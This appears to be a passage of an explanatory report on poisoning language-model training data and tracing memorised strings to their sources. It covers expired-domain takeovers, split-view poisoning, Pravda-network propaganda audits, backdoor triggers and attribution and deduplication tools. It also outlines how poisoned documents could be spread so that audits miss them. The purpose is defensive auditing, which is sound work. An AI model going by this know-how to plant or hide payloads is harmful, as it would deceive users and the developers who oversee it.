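The audit also doesn't show who wrote the scam pages or whether they were meant for models. The lists it started from record only that the sites defraud people. Nearly half of the 1,377 requests were unrelated to cryptocurrency or associated services. Many involved online shops, finance or collecting data from websites. Some scammers may also have wanted to reach models, but the models would produce the same output even if none did.

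### Addresses that change hands

Whether an address is harmful depends on who controls it when a program connects. Suppose a model learned the address of a weather service from tutorials written in 2023. The service closes in 2024 and its domain registration expires. In 2025 a criminal registers the domain and sets up a server that accepts the same requests. The model still writes the same line of code with the same probability, but the code now sends data to the criminal. A scanner that examines only the model cannot detect this, because nothing in the model has changed.

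An expired domain can also corrupt data before training. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and replace the images for anyone who downloads them later. The researchers found enough of these domains for sale to control a modest fraction of some popular datasets, but no sign that anyone was already doing so. They called the attack split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and those who later train on it see different content at the same address.

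More recently, Chen and colleagues showed how quickly an address's status can change. Requests that did not explicitly mention a known scam site still produced malicious addresses on 1,853 domains, of which 1,105 were missing from the original scam lists. Many of the newly found addresses were inactive when the researchers checked again. They also note that criminals sometimes hijack legitimate sites, and that a detection service may keep flagging a site after its owner has recovered it. The operation behind the $2,500 theft had moved to a new domain by August 2025.

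None of these cases involves someone registering an expired domain because a model had memorised it. But the attack would be straightforward and wouldn't require any influence over the training data. A criminal could even register an address that models tend to invent. An auditor who checks a memorised address should therefore record the date, because an address that is harmless now may be harmful a year later.

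### What the Pravda audits measured

False claims are harder to audit than addresses because they can appear in many wordings. The best-known suspected attempt to plant them on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

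Few people seem to read the Pravda sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from the German edition and concluded that they were mainly meant for chatbots. Researchers call the suspected strategy "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the people who coined the term still described influencing chatbots as a "potential intent" of the network. The low readership supports their suspicion, but cheap automated sites can attract few readers for other reasons.

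The most widely cited audit comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread. They report that the chatbots repeated false claims 33% of the time.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised the audit for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also argued that it used obscure questions and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that identified it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each prompt four times per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false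 claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Audits in 2026 also produced very different results. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a separate Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them.

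NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported more favourable results. NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods and found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". When NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, only two answers cited the Pravda network.

The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), which reported that Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in 71% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 in 70%. The researchers chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream news did not, and they counted a claim as repeated even when the answer attributed it to its source or warned that it was unconfirmed.

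| Audit | Questions | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Answers that repeat a false claim, by disputed rules | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts, both broad and narrow | Answers that support a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Answers that support or amplify a claim | About 17% |
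| GDI, 2026 | Topics without mainstream coverage | Answers that repeat a claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

Results can change severalfold depending on whether an audit counts every answer that repeats a false claim or only those that present it as true. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers in the test. The audits also used different models and questions, so their results don't show whether chatbots improved or got worse between 2025 and 2026.

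### Data voids and deliberate flooding

Alyukov and colleagues think most of the repeated claims come from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When a chatbot searches for such a topic, it may find only the sites that promote the false claim. They argue that if the Pravda network had influenced models more generally, its sites should also appear in answers about well-covered topics. But all 34 citations came from ten narrow prompts, and the three broad prompts about widely debunked claims produced none.

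This supports their explanation, but three prompts are little evidence for a conclusion about all well-covered topics. Nearly all the citations also came from Copilot, so the pattern may partly reflect how one chatbot searches. The researchers call the study preliminary and warn against generalising from it.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together, because a data void explains why a chatbot finds a false claim, and grooming is a theory about why someone published it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. However, a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

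A propagandist can also create a void by inventing an event. GDI asked models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. According to GDI, it hadn't, so mainstream news had nothing to report and the only coverage came from Russian state-aligned sites. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the claim as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

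The $2,500 theft involved a similar gap, since there was no official documentation to counter the scammers' version. In both cases, a small amount of text could have a large effect because little else had been written on the subject.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask questions that lead into a data void. If one question in 1,000 did, a failure rate of 70% on those questions would affect 0.07% of all answers. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregate data on how people use their chatbots, which would make a realistic estimate possible.

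### Text in the weights and text from a search

These audits mostly measured what chatbots do with live search, so they reveal little about what the models memorised. When a chatbot searches, the program adds text from web pages to the prompt, so a false claim can enter the answer even if the model's training data never included it. Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, makes this distinction in *AI Manipulation*, where he describes planting material for live search as an attack that leaves the model itself untouched.

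The term "LLM grooming" covers both routes, which has confused the debate. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the data chatbots retrieve, while the Bulletin article describes corruption inside the models.

Dates can help distinguish claims learned in training from claims found through search. NPR used false narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and a model trained before a narrative appeared could have found it only through search. The Volnoye claim dates from July 2026 and Mistral was repeating it by August, so the claim much more likely came from search than from training.

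An auditor can also repeat the question with search switched off. Looking for links in the answer is less reliable, because an answer without links may still be based on retrieved text. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything.

The clearest evidence of propaganda in a model's weights comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The study tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no chatbot training or search access, would complete known articles when given their first sentences. The model reproduced a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word, including a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine.

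DFRLab thinks Llama 405B memorised the article because Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. Other sites may have carried it too. The archive count is close to the 16 copies at which Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model began to recite text, but the comparison is rough because Llama 405B is about 50 times larger and learned from a much larger corpus.

A model does not necessarily memorise text that has been archived. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the site's text. Meta may have filtered those pages out. Many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, could not have been memorised because Common Crawl saved them without their text, which loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl's software doesn't run that code. The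 network's press releases were ordinary web pages, and Llama could recite one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary almost verbatim.

None of this tests the Pravda network itself. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Common Crawl contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single Common Crawl release has about 2 billion pages, so even if one release included 40,000 of these articles, they would make up only 0.002% of it. But they could be a large part of a model's training data on an obscure subject.

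DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the finding that 250 documents can poison a large model. But changing what a model says about the war in Ukraine is a different task from making it write gibberish after a trigger, because the training data includes much accurate reporting on the war. DFRLab's test also shows only that Llama can continue an RT article from its opening. It does not show whether the model would repeat the false claim in answer to a neutral question.

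The RT article also differs from a planted string in the usual sense. RT published it openly for human readers, and archives and perhaps other sites copied it. The model memorised false and politically motivated text, but nothing in the test suggests that RT wrote the article to influence language models.

Developers can block a site from live search at any time, but removing what a model has memorised is much harder and, according to DFRLab, takes a full retraining. The developers of TildeOpen therefore excluded the Pravda network's domains from their training data. This removes the network's own pages but not copies of its claims elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites cited as sources on Wikipedia and in notes that X users add to posts, so the claims could still get past a domain filter.

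A small experiment by GDI suggests this limitation also matters for search. GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results and compared 34 answers with and without the block. Blocked sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the block and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have supplied the same claims, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking.

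## Tracing a memorised string to its sources and deciding what to do

A search of the training corpus can show whether many people independently repeated an unexplained string or one person could have published every copy, but it cannot prove intent.

### Counting exact copies

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All copies of a string are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. Each search step halves the remaining list, so finding either one takes about 42 steps in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool can also return the documents that contain the string.

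Such an index can take up six times as much space as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index that needs 44% as much space as the text but is slower to search. They indexed 46 terabytes, including the Pile and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025, and put a search page online. Counting the occurrences of a short string took less than half a second, and counting those of a 1,000-byte string took up to 25 seconds.

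OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of a string that the auditor has chosen. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes their training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data.
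2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of each passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or to contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each passage, at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard score for how many distinctive words two texts share.

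OLMoTrace's preference for rare tokens should help with identifiers and odd triggers. But its limit of 10 documents makes a string with 11 copies look the same as one with 60,000. A matching passage also can't continue past a full stop or a line break, which may split a web address or a licence notice. An auditor can use OLMoTrace to find leads, and should then count the copies with a tool such as infini-gram.

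Ai2 advertises "full traceability back to training data" for Olmo 3, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output. The programmer Simon Willison asked the model for his own conference biography, and it wrongly called him a co-founder of the company co:here (*Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, 2025). The tracing tool matched stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to documents about other people, so the matches did not explain the mistake.

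### Finding altered copies

An exact search misses altered copies, from which a model can also learn. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built a search tool that allows for changed, added and missing words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. If $c_i$ is the similarity between the $i$-th word of the query and the $i$-th word of a possible match, the score for the whole phrase is

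$$1-\log_{\beta}\Bigl(1+\sum_i\bigl(\beta^{\,1-c_i}-1\bigr)\Bigr),\qquad \beta=10{,}000$$

An exact match scores 1, and one badly matching word lowers the score a lot. For example, the word pairs in "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have similarities of 0.63 and 0.85, which gives a score of 0.62. Extra or missing words lower the score further, though a word such as "the" has little effect.

Because the number of possible variations grows very quickly with the length of the query, the program builds matches one word at a time and drops any beginning that does not occur in the corpus. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The program also found test questions in training data that exact search had missed.

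The tool works best for ordinary prose. A random identifier has no meaning to compare, so exact search suits it better. The tool is also unlikely to connect a speech with its translations, although Kazdan and colleagues found that a translation can shift a capable model's weights in a similar direction to the original.

Code poses a different problem, because programmers often copy it and rename the variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens its score for ranking the true source near the top was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. A poisoned program whose variable names change from copy to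 copy could escape an exact search in the same way.

### Publishers, dates and surrounding text

Suppose an auditor finds two memorised strings and looks both up. One is a software licence header, and the other is an installation command found on only three websites. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Licence header | Installation command |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 60,000 | 250 |
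| Domains | 20,000 | 3 |
| Average copies per domain | 3 | 83 |
| When the copies first appeared | Over ten years | Within one week |
| Average copies per week in that period | 115 | 250 |
| Surrounding text | Unrelated programs | Similar pages about one product |

To plant the header, someone would have had to publish it on 20,000 domains over ten years. It is far more likely that programmers copied it for legal reasons, and the unrelated programs around it support that explanation. One person could have published all the copies of the command in an afternoon, so planting is possible, and the auditor has reason to check what the command does and who runs the three sites.

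The number of copies is the least useful row, because the wedding sentence in C4 had about as many copies as this header but may have come from a single source.

The number of domains can also mislead the auditor about how many people independently chose to repeat the text. GitHub is one domain with many unconnected programmers, so the auditor should count accounts on such a site. One operator can also run many domains or post on several platforms, and the scammers behind the $2,500 theft used four well-known ones. Shared registration details, servers or page layouts suggest a common operator.

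Anyone can put a false date on a web page, but an archived copy from 2016 shows that the text existed by then. The text may be older, since archives often save a page long after publication. The index that Xu and colleagues built includes only three Common Crawl releases, all from 2025, so it can't establish the header's ten-year history. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take a single machine 1,200 days.

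The auditor should search both the raw collection, which gives a fuller picture of who published a string, and the final training data, which shows how often it could have appeared in training. The two can differ considerably in size. Willison quotes Ai2's description of Dolma 3, a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens from which the developers built a training mix of 5.9 trillion after extensive deduplication.

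### Honest launches and well-hidden poison

An honest company could produce every number in the table's right-hand column. When it launches a programming tool, its main site, its documentation site and a press-release service may publish the same installation command on 250 pages in a week. Users with no connection to the company will probably write about the tool over the following months. If the model's developer collected the corpus just after the launch, it won't include those users' pages, so the auditor should also search the current web. Such launches are common and planted payloads are presumably rare, so most strings with this pattern will be harmless, for the same reason that most scanner alarms can be false.

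A planted string can also look like public text. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned documents covered many technical topics and took many forms, so the text around the payload varied nearly as much as the text around a licence header. The researchers put the documents straight into the corpus, so their experiments don't show how hard it would be to publish them on many independent sites. But an attacker wouldn't need 20,000 domains. If a few hundred documents are enough, posting them from different accounts over a year would make them resemble any moderately popular piece of documentation. Honest readers may then republish the planted text, adding publishers who are independent of the attacker.

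An auditor who already suspected the address could still find it in every document with an exact search. Ordinary tests of ability would not raise that suspicion. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models had average benchmark scores within one percentage point of clean models' scores.

Harmful behaviour can also come from data that nobody meant to poison. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that adding distracting material to a harmful request made OLMo 2 more likely to comply. The researchers traced this to the preference data, in which each example marks one answer as better than another. They attribute the problem to contamination rather than deliberate injection.

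### Estimating which documents caused an output

Finding a string in a document does not show that the document taught it to the model. Influence functions estimate how much worse the model would predict an output $y$ if its training had left out a document $z$:

$$I(z,y)=\nabla L(y)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, and $H$ describes how the gradient changes with the weights. $H$ is far too large to compute for a language model, and the available methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

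For famous quotations, this approach has returned near-identical passages. It does less well on facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested it on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they trained one model on all the data and another after removing the sentences that mention both places and many that mention only one. They then studied the facts that only the first model had learned.

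Even with the best method, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences under one method mentioned only one part. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such sentences may have helped the model indirectly, but they do not state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on these scores could lead people to blame the wrong publisher or delete the wrong data.

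Attribution is harder when a fact is repeated across many documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. They measured what share of those documents each attribution method put at the top of its ranking. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share fell from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC.

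Part of the reason is that the usual loss gives little weight to tokens that a model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token,

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p=0.99$, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. For an auditor this is the worst possible weighting, because the tokens of a firmly memorised string are the ones a model predicts with near certainty. Averaging over a whole document then buries the few tokens that matter.

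Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also tested the new loss on an existing benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy on the relevant facts fell by 40% using TRAK's new ranking and 8% using its old one, so the new ranking had placed more of the documents that mattered near the top. All their tests on invented facts used one-token answers, so the results may not hold for a long address or command.

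Plain word matching with BM25 did well throughout the tests on invented facts because the documents and questions shared distinctive names. A rare address is also distinctive, so an auditor tracing one should start with a text search.

Attribution is more useful when the response doesn't repeat any fixed text. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples with a short trigger that changed the response's sentiment. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that used the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly. But the auditor had to start with a prompt that set off the backdoor, and pretraining datasets are vastly larger than this one.

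Researchers often test only a sample of a large corpus. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an influence study that sampled about 5.68 million of Dolma 3's 1.26 billion documents. That was enough for the study's purpose of comparing broad categories of writing. But if the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of that size would include about one on average, and none about a third of the time.

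In the same study, the researchers made the model unlearn the literary documents that most influenced its social reasoning. Its score on the social reasoning test fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents. An auditor could run a similar check on a suspected payload by making the model unlearn the whole group of suspect documents.

### What deduplication changes

A developer could delete every repeated passage without working out which were planted or by whom, but this would remove speeches, licence notices and working addresses along with any payloads. It would also remove much of the text from which a model learns facts. Treating all repetition as harmless would leave every payload in place.

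Ordinary deduplication keeps one or a few copies of a duplicated item. Its effect on a planted string depends on what it compares. If it compares whole documents, it will keep most of the 60,000 licence headers, because the code below them differs. It will also miss poison of the kind Souly and colleagues used, because their documents shared only the trigger.

A program that compares shorter passages would remove more of both kinds. If it left one copy in ten, the licence header would still have 6,000 copies, probably enough for the model to recite it. An attack with 250 documents would have 25 left, and in the tests by Souly and colleagues even 100 were too few. Deduplication might then stop the attack without anyone noticing it. But a trigger of a few tokens is shorter than many ordinary phrases, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove much normal writing.

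### The costs of the two errors

An auditor can mistake harmless text for a payload, or miss a real payload. Deleting one licence notice by mistake does little damage, but a rule that deleted every licence, quotation and address would make the model noticeably worse. Missing one payload can let an attacker steal money or run a program on a user's computer. The possible responses differ in how they handle each error.

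| Response | If the string is harmless | If it is a payload |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | The model can still use it | The danger remains |
| Deduplicate before the next training run | The model may recite it less often | The attack may fail, or survive in varied documents |
| Remove it and retrain | The model loses useful text, and the developer pays for the training | The behaviour should disappear if the auditor found every variant |
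| Block it at output | Users can't get it when they need it | It no longer reaches users of the service but stays in the weights |

Let $q$ be the probability that the string is a payload, $M$ the cost of leaving a payload in place, and $F$ the cost of blocking a harmless string. If the block works, it is worthwhile when $qM$ exceeds $(1-q)F$, or

$$q>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

With invented costs of $F=1$ and $M=99$, the developer should block the string if there is more than a 1% chance that it is a payload. Retraining costs the same whether or not the suspicion is correct. If that cost is $R=50$ on the same scale, retraining is worthwhile only when $qM>R$, which means a probability above about 51%. A developer can therefore block a suspicious address at once, delete it from the corpus for the next model, and retrain the current model only if further evidence supports the suspicion.

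Blocking works best for an exact address or command. It can't stop a payload that is new gibberish each time, and people who have downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter. It is usually best to keep a licence header, perhaps with fewer copies in the training data.

If the developer retrains, deleting only the documents that a search or attribution method flags may not be enough. In the OLMo 2 case, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that removing the flagged examples reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples reduced it by 78%, with a modest loss of ability when done at large scale. Removing all data generated by the problematic source models reduced it by 85%. Developers therefore have good reason to record the source of every document, even when its text looks harmless.

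### Auditing without the corpus

Someone with only a model's weights can test what a string does but cannot count or date its copies in the training data, which is why Willison says that nobody can check most open-weight models for poisoned data. A public index can partly substitute for the training data. If it contains thousands of independent copies of a string, the model very likely learned the string from ordinary public text, but if it contains none, the string's origin is still unknown.

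An outsider who can only query a service can document that it produced a harmful string on a certain date. If search is off and the string is long and arbitrary, it probably came from training, although the company may have put it into hidden instructions. The outsider can't tell who wrote the string or why.

An outsider who has a collection of possible source documents can rank them by how well they support a model's answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested this by training nine models on an invented encyclopedia and ranking its articles for each answer. Some articles in the collection covered the right subject but lacked the crucial fact. On average, the best existing search method scored 37.3% for finding the true sources among its top ten articles, and the paper's own method scored 52.2%. The researchers knew that the models had trained on the encyclopedia,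 but an outsider investigating a commercial model seldom knows whether the collection contains the true source.

### What the EU summaries disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to list their main datasets, describe their web crawlers and the period of collection, and name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can name the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. Developers give the size of the data only in very broad ranges and need not disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources.

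The summary is not enough to trace a string. Three small sites might not appear on the list. If the copies were on GitHub, the summary would show that the developer had scraped GitHub, but not which pages, how many copies there were or when they appeared.

The collection period is more useful because it can rule out a source. If a string first appeared on the web after the crawl ended, the model did not learn it from that crawl. The European Commission also recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped content from a domain missing from the list. A benchmark's maintainers could therefore ask whether a developer scraped the repository that contains their canary, but the developer is free to refuse.

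The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the summary correctly, but it does not check whether a particular text was in the training data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. Enforcement did not begin until 2 August 2026, so there may be more by now. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the rule took effect in August 2025.

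A developer could help auditors much more, without publishing its corpus, by running a service that takes a suspicious string and returns only the number of copies in the training data, the number of domains they came from and the earliest date. The EU template does not require such a service. Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace, a similar tool, can work for any model if the company that holds the training data runs it.
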